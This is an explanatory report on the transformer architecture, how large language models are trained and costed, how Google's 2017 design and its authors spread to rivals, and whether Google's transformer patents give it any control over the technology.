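# The open publication of the transformer and whether frontier AI laboratories can keep an advantage from private training know-how

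## What is a transformer, and what kinds of knowledge go into training a large model?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes text or other sequential data by letting each position in the sequence draw information directly from other positions. Eight researchers working at Google published the design in June 2017, and the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all based on it. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time, compete using a design that anyone can read. This raises the question of what a laboratory could know about training that its rivals will not soon know too, and whether that knowledge is enough to keep it ahead.

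### How attention works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors layer by layer until they hold enough information about the context to predict the next token. The numbers that govern these revisions are the model's parameters, or weights, which are set by training rather than by hand.

The characteristic step is attention. The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of parameters and so gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query stands for the kind of information the token needs, the key for the kind it can supply, and the value for the information itself. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the whole operation as

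softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives every token a weighted average of the values.

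The phrase "the river bank" can serve as an example, with invented numbers and d = 4. The query for "bank" has dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys for "the", "river" and "bank". Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Two thirds of the new vector for "bank" therefore comes from "river", so later layers work with a vector that represents the side of a river rather than a lender. Without the division by √d, "river" would have taken 87% of the weight. The division matters more as d grows, because dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger. Vaswani and colleagues added it because they suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes.

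A real model runs many such calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own matrices, and the 2017 design had eight heads. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. A weighted average ignores word order, so the 2017 model adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each vector to mark its position.

### Why training runs in parallel

Before 2017, the usual neural network for language was recurrent. It processed a sentence from left to right, computing its state at each word from its state at the previous word. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needed 1,000 sequential steps, no matter how many chips were available. With attention, the number of sequential steps within a layer stays constant regardless of the text's length, but the number of token pairs to score grows with the square of the length.

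The trade is worthwhile because the chips that train neural networks can do many operations at once, but are used inefficiently when operations must wait for earlier results. In *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the design, Uszkoreit (2017) wrote that it sped up training by up to ten times. The larger of the two main 2017 models trained for three and a half days on eight chips. It scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An ensemble of Google's previous translation system had scored 26.3 with about eight times the computation.

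The first transformer was built for translation and had an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole source sentence, and each position can draw on every other. The decoder produces the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's output. In the decoder, a mask keeps each position from drawing on later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

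Most large language models today are decoder-only. They drop the encoder and keep the masked stack, so a prompt and its answer form one continuous sequence. In Uszkoreit's example sentence, "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", an encoder can use "river" to settle the meaning of "bank" at "bank" itself, while a decoder-only model has to combine the two words at a later position. In exchange, every position in a training text becomes a separate exercise in predicting the next token, and the model can do all of these exercises in parallel because the correct continuation is already known. When it writes new text, it produces one token at a time.

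Recent models still closely resemble the original transformer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes its architecture as a decoder-only transformer based on the 2017 paper, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) does the same. The biggest change since 2017 is probably the mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative feed-forward networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. Microsoft's model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for any one token.

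### Pre-training and post-training

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. This stage takes most of the computation and gives the model most of its knowledge.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training sequence in unusual detail. The team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. The next stage, often called mid-training, used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and lengthened the passages the model can handle from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. For post-training, the last stage, the team made five copies of the model and trained each by reinforcement learning in one domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. In reinforcement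 learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and trained it on worked demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

Microsoft AI divides the stages in much the same way. The earlier stages gave its model broad competence but did not determine how it should behave, how it should carry out long tasks or how much computation it should spend on an answer. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory is less developed for post-training, especially for reinforcement learning, so they had to find good settings by trial and error. For one step, they tested four learning rates at once, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

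### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A simple rule gives a fair estimate:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated that working out the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four.

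A model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters and 20 trillion (2 × 10¹³) training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about half a million times the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used to train the larger translation model of 2017. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of parameters active per token. The total for the largest *K2-Horizon* model, with 23.6 billion active parameters and 15.1 trillion tokens, comes to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total for Microsoft's model comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁴.

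The rule leaves out the compute needed to score pairs of tokens, which is small for short passages but not for passages of 512,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning needs a different count, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one pass to generate the text and another to compare it with a reference model, which raises the six to roughly ten. C also covers only one finished run. It omits the earlier experiments, which take up most of the compute that AI laboratories buy, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

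### Five layers of knowledge

A developer needs five layers of knowledge to produce such a model, and some spread to other developers much more easily than others.

| Layer | Can people write it down? | Can outsiders see it? | Can one person carry it in their head? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Yes, in a few pages | Yes, if the weights are public; otherwise little | Yes |
| Training recipe | Mostly | Hardly at all | The main points |
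| Data | The methods, yes; the text itself is a mass of files | Only through hints in the model's output | The methods, but not the text |
| Infrastructure practice | The code, yes; the judgement only in part | No | Much of it exists nowhere else |
| Trained weights | Only as a file of numbers | Only the model's behaviour, unless the developer releases them | No |

Architecture is the kind of training knowledge that spreads most easily. The K2 team took the depth, width and number of attention heads for three of its models from Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. When a company offers its model only through a website or a paid interface, outsiders have to guess at these details.

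The recipe is the set of choices about how to train: the order of the stages, the size of each correction, the number of tokens per batch. These choices fit in a couple of tables, but finding them is expensive and the evidence for them is often thin. The K2 team first planned to use batches about as large as those of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a published recipe. They halved the batch size after trials on small models favoured the change, though the benefit on text held back from training was about 1% at best and in one case slightly negative. An outsider has little chance of reconstructing a choice like that from the finished weights, let alone the options the team rejected.

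Training data is separate from the knowledge of how to prepare it. The training text released with *K2-Horizon* fills 21.6 terabytes, too much for anyone to memorise, but an engineer could pass on a lesson about preparing data in one sentence. For example, Microsoft AI found that its models learned more from Wikipedia's raw markup than from cleaned-up text, although the markup is about three times as long. The company published this finding but withheld the full list of its datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons. Even most open-weight releases, which make a model's weights public, leave the training text, its preparation or the full recipe undisclosed or only partly documented, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

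Infrastructure practice means keeping thousands of chips usefully at work for weeks. Part of it is measurement. Microsoft rejected a variant of its architecture that needed about 3% less arithmetic for the same result because it took about 22% more time on the company's own machines. Other parts are harder to measure. Near step 199,555 of the K2 team's largest run, the model's error rose sharply. An automatic monitor restarted the run from a checkpoint about 55 steps earlier, but the error repeatedly rose again in nearly the same place. A rollback of about 3,500 steps stopped the problem, but it returned a little later in the run. The monitor then restarted the run more than forty times before a deeper rollback got past the problem. The team had deliberately left this loop without an automatic stop so that an engineer would notice and decide how far to go back. Anyone can now see what the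 engineers did in the team's published training logs, but that doesn't mean they would know what to do the next time.

All this work produces the model's weights. The weights of the largest K2 model take up 758 gigabytes, and anyone who copies them gets the model's full capability but not the knowledge of how to build its successor. Someone who can only use the model sees just its answers, but these are worth something too, because a rival can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

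"Training know-how" covers the recipe, how to prepare data, how to run the infrastructure, and the record of what failed. Microsoft AI sees its strength in this know-how more than in any particular model. In its report, it calls the combination of data pipelines, training systems and tests a "hill-climbing machine", meant to make each model better than the last.

### Tacit knowledge and spillovers

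Economists and philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for the part of a skill that is hard to put into words. The usual reference is Michael Polanyi's 1966 line "we can know more than we can tell", quoted in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). People acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside someone more experienced, and they need some of it even to apply written instructions, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out.

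A spillover is a benefit that one firm's research brings to other firms that did not pay for it. Epoch AI lists gossip between researchers, job changes and reconstructing a method from public hints as ways this happens among AI laboratories. Tacit knowledge spills over less readily. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) reviews evidence that it fades quickly with distance, and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) describes hiring as a central way it moves between organisations.

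### Three meanings of advantage

When people say that a laboratory is ahead, they may mean that it has an advantage in capability, cost or profit. It has a capability advantage if its best model can do things no rival's model can. It has a cost advantage if it spends less than its rivals to reach a given level of performance, either in training the model or in running it for customers. It has a profit advantage if it earns more than its rivals after all expenses, including research. Any of these advantages is durable if it lasts even though rivals are trying to catch up.

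Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may be aiming for cheaper models more than for the most capable ones, and it names research costs as the main reason AI companies do not yet make a profit. A follower that got its methods through spillovers could in principle avoid much of that expense, and so do better financially than the leaders while trailing them in capability. So far this saving looks only partial. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the American leaders, still use much more of it on experiments than on their final training runs.

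## How did the 2017 transformer paper become common property?

Google published the transformer, so its rivals could learn about it without relying on gossip or poached staff. The eight researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need* on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 12 June 2017. Google released working code a week later and described the design on its research blog on 31 August. In December the researchers presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in Long Beach, California. Google also applied for a patent, so the transformer became common property in practice but not in law.

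### What outsiders received

Vaswani and colleagues described their models closely enough for a stranger to rebuild them. The smaller of the two main ones had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, vectors with 512 entries, and feed-forward networks with an inner width of 2,048. For English to German they used a public set of about 4.5 million sentence pairs, in batches of roughly 25,000 tokens per language. They also gave the formula for the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the parameters:

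rate = (1/√d) × min(1/√s, s/(w√w))

Here d is the vector length (512), s is the current training step, and w is the number of warm-up steps (4,000). With these values, the learning rate rises in a straight line to about 0.0007 at step 4,000, then falls to 0.00014 at step 100,000, where training ended. Finding a schedule like this takes many trial runs, and anyone who copied the formula could skip them.

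All of this ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, the graphics chips most researchers used to train neural networks. The smaller model took 0.4 seconds per step and finished in about twelve hours. The larger one took a second per step for 300,000 steps, or three and a half days, so a university group could afford to train either model.

The transformer paper gives two different BLEU scores for English-to-French translation. The abstract of the arXiv version gives 41.8, but the body of that version gives 41.0, as does the conference version. The difference matters a little because the best earlier result, from an ensemble of several models, was 41.29. On the lower figure, the transformer beat every previous single model but not that ensemble. However, it used about a fiftieth of the ensemble's computation, which mattered more to anyone deciding whether to switch.

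The paper even recorded some of what did not work. Vaswani and colleagues reported 18 variations on the smaller model. With a single attention head, the model scored 0.9 BLEU lower than with the best setting, and 32 heads were also worse than eight. Replacing the sines and cosines that mark word order with learned vectors made almost no difference. But a note on contributions credits Niki Parmar with building and testing "countless model variants", most of which were never published, so the paper contained only part of what the team knew.

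The code supplied much of what was still missing. In *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*, Kaiser (2017) announced a software package that contained the transformer, scripts for preparing the standard datasets, and the settings that had worked best for Google. It also handled details that are easy to get wrong, such as padding sentences of different lengths to fit into one batch. With it, a small transformer reached 24.9 BLEU for English to German after a day on a single GPU, while Google's previous translation system had reached 24.6 after a day on 96 GPUs. The package index Ecosyste.ms lists Tensor2Tensor under an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Uszkoreit invited readers of Google's blog to train their own transformers with "just a few commands". By March 2019 the design was ordinary teaching material. In *Transformer Networks for State of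 the Art Natural Language Processing*, the blogger danieltakeshi (2019) explained that he had finally studied it partly because a university course had set it as homework.

### Why Google gave it away

Publishing was the normal thing to do. Two months before the transformer paper, Goldie and Britz (2017) wrote in *Introducing tf-seq2seq*, a post on Google's research blog, that the company's translation system had limited impact because outsiders lacked the software to train such models. They treated this as a defect and released software to fix it. In his announcement, Kaiser likewise asked outsiders to contribute their own models and datasets, so that the whole field would share a set of baselines.

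Publishing also served Google's own interests. Technology companies often release new techniques to get feedback, attract talent and build a community of supporters, as a column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) points out. Recruitment probably mattered a lot in 2017, when the people Google wanted to hire could take academic posts and expected to publish under their own names. Google also relied heavily on other people's papers, and the transformer drew on published work from universities and competitors. A laboratory that used such work without publishing its own would have found it harder to hire the people who wrote it.

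The way Google Brain, where several of the authors worked, allocated its chips may also have helped. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight authors, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that everyone had one credit for computing power and researchers could pool their credits. Under such a system, a team could pursue an idea without first persuading an executive that it was worth money. That is good for research, but it also means that nobody has to ask what the idea would be worth if the company kept it to itself.

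Most of the evidence in the paper concerned translation, so the design's commercial value looked like that of a better translator. The researchers expected it to be more broadly useful. They tested it on parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure, and found that with little adjustment it beat all but one earlier system. They also planned to try it on images, audio and video. In the month the paper appeared, Google's researchers released a single model trained on translation, speech, parsing and image recognition together. But nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers foresaw a business selling general-purpose text models.

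Patel asked Shazeer whether Google should have kept the transformer to itself. Shazeer answered that Google probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, and that what other companies do often reveals it. He added that the economy is "not a fixed pie", so rivals can gain without Google losing. Shazeer helped to give the design away, so he has an obvious reason to take this view. But he was also admitting that Google had not recognised the transformer's value, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, supported this in the same interview. Google had an internal chatbot, Meena, which employees enjoyed talking to during the pandemic. The company judged it by the standards of a search engine, found that it made too many factual errors and sometimes said offensive things, and did not release it. Dean said they had not appreciated how useful a chatbot could be for things nobody would ask a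 search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet.

### From GPT to GPT-3

OpenAI was the first to show what else the design could do. In June 2018 Alec Radford and colleagues there introduced GPT, which had 117 million parameters. They took the decoder from the 2017 paper and trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then adjusted it for each task with a small number of labelled examples. A different group of Google researchers, which included Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, had published a decoder-only transformer that January, and Radford and colleagues cited it. Their own contribution was to combine the architecture with pre-training on general text. When they replaced the transformer with a recurrent network, the average score across their tasks fell by 5.6 points.

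Google responded within months with BERT, which Jacob Devlin and colleagues published in October 2018. BERT kept the transformer's encoder and dropped the decoder. The researchers hid 15% of the tokens in a text and trained the model to fill them in, so it could use the words on both sides of a gap. They made the smaller of their two models the same size as GPT to allow a fair comparison, so Google was by then learning from OpenAI, which had built GPT on Google's transformer. In November they released the trained weights, so someone with a single GPU could adapt a leading model to a new task in a few hours without paying for the pre-training.

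GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, changed the architecture very little. OpenAI moved a normalisation step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, and doubled the length of text the model could process to 1,024 tokens. The larger change was in scale, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and training text from eight million web pages. The model could attempt tasks such as summarising or translating without task-specific training, though often badly. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version's weights because it feared misuse, then released them in November 2019.

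OpenAI took the same approach much further with GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 14,000 times the computation used to train the larger translation model of 2017. The main architectural change was to restrict attention in some layers to nearby tokens, which saves computation on long texts. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested such a restriction as future work. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI described the model in a long paper but kept the weights private and sold access through an interface.

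The published architecture changed little between 2017 and 2020. OpenAI used a different training objective and much more text, and was willing to spend money on a bet that larger models would be better. Google could have used the same objective and gathered as much text, and it had more computing power than OpenAI.

### The eight authors

The people who knew the most about transformers spread almost as widely as the paper. Illia Polosukhin had apparently left Google before the December conference, since his entry in the published version lists a private email address and, in a footnote, Google as the place where he did the work. Aidan Gomez had only ever been an intern, according to the journalist Stephen Marche. By July 2023 all eight authors had left. VentureBeat listed their new positions in March 2024, when seven of them appeared together at a conference held by the chip maker Nvidia.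 The table shows those positions, later moves, and what each author contributed in 2017 according to the paper's note.

| Author | Part in the 2017 work | After leaving Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention | Co-founded Inceptive, a biotechnology company |
| Ashish Vaswani | Designed and built the first models with Polosukhin | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI; joined Nvidia in 2026 |
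| Illia Polosukhin | Designed and built the first models with Vaswani | Co-founded NEAR Protocol, a blockchain project |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed the scaling by √d, the multiple heads and the word-order signal | Co-founded Character.AI; returned to Google in 2024; left for OpenAI in 2026 |
| Niki Parmar | Built, tuned and tested model variants | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Llion Jones | Wrote the first codebase and made the models run efficiently | Co-founded Sakana AI |
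| Łukasz Kaiser | Designed and wrote parts of Tensor2Tensor | Joined OpenAI |
| Aidan Gomez | Designed and wrote parts of Tensor2Tensor | Co-founded Cohere |

Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it decided not to push ahead with a chatbot he had championed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. In August 2024 Google brought him and part of his team back in a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that also gave it non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology. He became a co-lead of Gemini, and The Star's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) notes that he has received credit for helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT. Less than two years after returning, he left for OpenAI, where he leads research on architecture.

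The $2.7 billion also covered a licence, so it was not the price of one person's knowledge alone. Even so, Google paid a very large sum to bring back someone whose best-known idea was free to everyone. One explanation, given in Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), is that the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, and experience of running enormous experiments, that papers and code do not contain. In the same month Nvidia hired the Essential AI team, including Vaswani.

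### Could secrecy have held rivals back?

If Google had kept the transformer's design to itself in June 2017, most of the parts would still have been public. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translation system, so that the decoder could draw on every word of the source sentence. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google, including Uszkoreit, used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their system only had to choose a label, which is easier than writing a translation. In early 2017 Zhouhan Lin and colleagues applied several sets of attention weights to a single sentence, an idea close to the transformer's multiple heads, although their model still had a recurrent network underneath.

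Facebook was the most threatening rival. In May 2017, about a month before the transformer paper, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published ConvS2S, a translation system with no recurrence. It used convolution, in which each position draws on a fixed window of neighbours, and added attention between the decoder and the encoder. Like Google, Facebook wanted a network that could process a whole sentence in parallel, and it already had most of the design. The remaining step was to use attention inside the encoder and decoder as well.

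That step looks smaller now than it did then. Parikh's paper had been available for a year, and no outside group had turned it into a translation system. A rival who tried might also have given up early, because the idea needed good engineering to work well. The note in the 2017 paper credits the move to Tensor2Tensor with "greatly improving results". A reasonable guess, though nobody can test it, is that secrecy would have kept Google ahead for one or two years. The lead could have lasted longer if convolutional networks had kept improving fast enough to satisfy everyone, or ended sooner if Polosukhin or someone else who left early had taken the idea elsewhere.

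Secrecy would not have stopped rivals from building language models in the meantime. At least two groups outside Google published successful pre-trained models using recurrent networks in early 2018, before GPT appeared. Recurrent models would have been weaker and harder to scale, but by showing that pre-training on general text works, they would have given people a strong reason to look for a faster architecture.

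Google also probably would not have used the extra time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the transformer paper. Google had the design all that time, kept several of its inventors until 2021, and had a working chatbot by the time of the pandemic, but it had not decided to sell one. If the design had been secret, Google could have taken a couple of years longer to recognize the value of chatbots and lost little, but publication allowed another company to recognize it first.

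Google lost that market, and lost most of the paper's authors to companies that now compete with it, but it also gained from publishing. It began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019, so the column in Advisor Perspectives overstates the case when it describes the transformer as lying in "relative hibernation" at Google for years. Outsiders improved the design at their own expense, and Google could read their papers too. By March 2024 other researchers had cited the original paper more than 100,000 times, according to NVIDIA. Some of that work, especially GPT, showed Google what the transformer could be used for.

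## Do patents give anyone control over the transformer?

Google holds patents on the transformer in the United States, Europe, Japan and several other places, and the main ones should last until 2038. In principle, it could ask a court to make OpenAI or Anthropic pay for using the design or stop using it. Nothing on the public record suggests that it has tried. In 2026, several other patent holders brought patent suits against OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of them says its patents cover attention.

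### How patents work

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the owner has to publish a description that would let a skilled person reproduce the invention. A patent doesn't give the owner permission to use the invention, because someone else may hold an earlier patent on part of it.

A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what others may not do. An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim includes everything in another claim and adds something. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element of that claim, or a close equivalent. A claim with fewer elements therefore covers more products, but it is also easier to invalidate, because a single earlier publication containing all its elements is enough. Several earlier publications together can also invalidate it if combining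 them would have been obvious.

The priority date determines which work counts as earlier. A company can secure one with a cheap provisional application, which the patent office does not examine. The company then has a year to file a full application, which keeps the provisional date only for what the provisional described. The patent lasts 20 years from the filing of the full application.

American law also allows continuations, which are new applications with the same description and priority date as an earlier one but different claims. The owner can file them as long as one application in the family is still pending. A company can therefore study what its competitors sell and write claims that cover those products, provided the original description supports the claims.

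### Google's two patent families

Google filed its first provisional application on 23 May 2017, 20 days before the researchers posted their paper. In the United States it could have waited, because inventors have a year to file after publishing their own work. European law has no such general grace period, so Google would have lost its European patent if it had published first. The order still matters there, because the paper would count as prior art against anything missing from the May application. In a search report listed in the European Patent Office's *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2023), the examiner put the transformer paper in a category for documents cited for special reasons, such as doubt about a priority date.

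Google filed a second provisional application in August 2017 and the full international application on 23 May 2018, the last day allowed. Patents normally last twenty years from the full filing, so these would expire on 23 May 2038. The US Patent Office sometimes extends a patent to make up for its own delays, but the family's second patent, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020), *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks*, got no extension, according to its front page. Google must also pay fees three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after each US patent is granted, or the patent lapses early. The next payment for the second patent is due in January 2028.

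A separate patent family covers the decoder-only version, which matters more for today's language models. Its priority date is 27 October 2017, more than seven months before OpenAI introduced GPT. The published application, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), claims a method that joins the input and the output so far into one sequence, runs it through masked self-attention layers, scores every possible next token and selects one. This is, in outline, how a chatbot writes an answer. The US Patent Office granted the first patent in this family in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, according to Trea's *Ryan Sepassi*, a list of one inventor's patents. Examiners often make applicants narrow their claims before a grant, so Google's granted claims may be narrower than those in the published application.

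| | Original transformer | Decoder-only transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First provisional application | 23 May 2017 | 27 October 2017 |
| Full application | 23 May 2018 | 29 October 2018 |
| American patents, with year of grant | 10,452,978 (2019); 10,719,764 (2020); 10,956,819 and 11,113,602 (2021); 11,893,483 (2024); 12,217,173 (2025) | 11,556,786 (2023); 11,886,998 (2024); 12,271,817, 12,299,572 and 12,299,573 (2025) |
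| Expected expiry, before any extension | 23 May 2038 | 29 October 2038 |

Google was still adding to both families in 2025. The latest original-family patent in the table in Patent Leaderboard's *Illia Polosukhin* dates from February of that year, and Patent Leaderboard also lists three decoder-only grants in April and May. Google has also kept the decoder-only family open by filing a continuation on 13 January 2023, four days before the first decoder-only patent issued. That continuation became Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks*.

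Patents apply only in the country or region that grants them. By about May 2024, the original patent family included four patents each in Australia, Japan and South Korea, three in Canada, and one each in Europe, Brazil and Russia, according to the European Patent Office. The office lists a published application in China but no granted patent there. A Chinese laboratory does not infringe an American patent by training a transformer in China, but it might if it ran the model on American servers for American customers.

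### Does the original patent cover decoder-only models?

Claim 1 of Google's second transformer patent, 10,719,764, covers a decoder with self-attention and does not list an encoder among the parts (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks*). People often say that patents don't give anyone control over the transformer, and in an online discussion, *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, one commenter writes that Google's patent "explicitly only covered encoder/decoder architectures" and so leaves out GPT-2. This is right about the family's first patent, 10,452,978, whose main claim requires an encoder. The abstract, which is the same throughout the family, also describes an encoder, but an abstract does not define what a patent covers.

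| Element of claim 1 | In a typical decoder-only chatbot | Room for argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers running a network that transduces (converts) an input sequence into an output sequence | The model turns a prompt into an answer | Some: the model may just be continuing one text |
| A decoder that receives "a respective representation of each of the network inputs" | The model receives a vector for each token of the prompt | A lot: the representations may have to come from an encoder |
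| One or more decoder layers that, at each generation step, receive and produce a vector for each earlier output position | A simple program does this | A lot: commercial systems usually process only the newest token |
| Self-attention over the earlier output positions | Yes, and over the prompt too | Little |
| A query, keys and values derived from the layer's inputs | Yes | Little |

The first element is probably not a serious obstacle for Google. The patent's description gives answering questions and summarising text as examples of transduction, and people use chatbots for both.

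The second element would cause a longer dispute. Google's best argument relies on claim 7, a dependent claim that adds attention from the decoder to an encoder's output. Courts generally presume that a dependent claim adds something its parent lacks, so claim 1 should not require this connection. The description also defines an encoded representation loosely, as a vector or other ordered collection of numbers, and the vector for a prompt token fits that definition.

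A defendant would point out that claims 2 and 7 both mention "the encoded representations", although claim 1 never introduces anything by that name. The word "the" has to refer back to something, and the obvious candidate is the representation of each input in claim 1, which would then be the output of an encoder. The description also helps the defendant, since its summary presents a system with both an encoder and a decoder. Judges use the description to interpret a claim, but they are reluctant to use it to add a part that the claim leaves out.

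Winning this argument could create another problem for Google. A claim is invalid if the description does not show that the inventors had invented everything the claim covers, and the original family describes encoders working with decoders. In the decoder-only application, Shazeer and colleagues presented removing the encoder as an advantage because it greatly reduces the model's parameter count and memory needs. A defendant could cite this as evidence that leaving out the encoder was a further invention that the original application did not contain. This evidence would not be conclusive, because an improvement can be patentable and still fall within an older, broader claim.

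Read literally, the third element of claim 1 does not cover how commercial systems generate text. It requires each layer to receive and produce a vector for every earlier position at each step. A simple program does this when it writes the 500th token of an answer by recalculating the vectors for all 499 earlier tokens in every layer. Commercial systems instead store the keys and values of earlier tokens and calculate only what the newest token needs. Google could argue that the two methods are equivalent because they produce the same output.

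Claim 1 also refers to generation steps, so it fits reinforcement learning and customer use, where the model generates text, better than pre-training, where it does not. A company that pre-trained a model in one country and served it from another would therefore face most of its patent risk in the second country.

Google's later claims look like an attempt to get around some of these difficulties. *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), a continuation filed in September 2021, claims a method of generating a sequence one output at a time and mentions neither an encoder nor an input sequence. The claimed network receives "one or more" earlier outputs, so a defendant would find it harder to avoid the claim by storing old results. A dependent claim specifies that the outputs are tokens of text. These are again the claims as published. Google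 had seen GPT-3 by the time it filed the continuation, but the description is still the one from 2018, so Google would have to show that the old description supports the new claims.

Google has a reasonable argument, on the wording alone, that claim 1 of the second patent covers decoder-only models, though a court could easily disagree. The decoder-only patent family avoids the question of the encoder and probably gives Google a stronger case, depending on how much it had to narrow those claims.

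### Why Google has not sued

It is very unlikely that Google has filed a patent suit over the transformer, because such a suit would be among the most widely reported patent cases in years. *Google LLC*, a page in Stanford Law School's patent litigation database, lists Google as the party asserting patents in one case, against Sonos, a maker of wireless speakers that had already sued Google. The database has 81 entries in which Google is the alleged infringer, though some cases appear more than once. It is incomplete, since it omits an earlier suit that Google brought against Sonos in 2020, and it would not show private letters or licences.

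Google does seek patents on many of its AI inventions, as Sheridan, its head of patent policy, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023. Sheridan said the company had more than 62,000 patents worldwide, including over 27,000 in the United States (Sheridan 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*).

The most likely reason Google has not enforced its transformer patents is that it would have a lot to lose. Its products use thousands of techniques that other companies developed, and Microsoft and Amazon, which back OpenAI and Anthropic, have large patent portfolios. If Google sued one of these companies, it could expect a countersuit against its search engine, its cloud business or Gemini. Google also partly owns Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so suing Anthropic would mean suing a large customer and reducing the value of its own investment. The patents have some deterrent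 value while no court has ruled on them, and Google would lose that permanently if a court found them invalid.

Google has also promised, in the Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge described in its *Patent Programs*, not to assert "certain Google patents" against developers, distributors or users of free or open-source software unless they attack first. The pledge stays in force if Google sells the patents. But it covers only the patents Google has chosen to include, and it doesn't help a company that sells access to a closed model.

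The open-source licence on Google's transformer code may protect more people. Tensor2Tensor is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users a licence to any patent claims that the contributed code necessarily infringes. Anyone who sues claiming that the code infringes a patent loses that patent licence. But the Apache licence covers only that software, so a laboratory that writes its own transformer from the description in the paper, as the leading ones have, can't assume that it applies.

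Google also belongs to LOT Network, a group it helped launch in 2014. If a member's patent ends up with a company whose business is suing over patents, the other members are protected from lawsuits over that patent. Google therefore can't easily profit at other members' expense by selling the transformer patents to such a company.

In October 2024, OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively, but reserved the right to act against anyone who threatens it with a claim, helps others to do so, or harms the company or its users. The last exception is vague enough to cover a lot. In Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024), the patent lawyer Dina Blikshteyn explains that such a pledge lets other companies use the technology as long as they don't sue OpenAI. She also calls it a public relations move, made while authors, newspapers and programmers were suing OpenAI over copyright.

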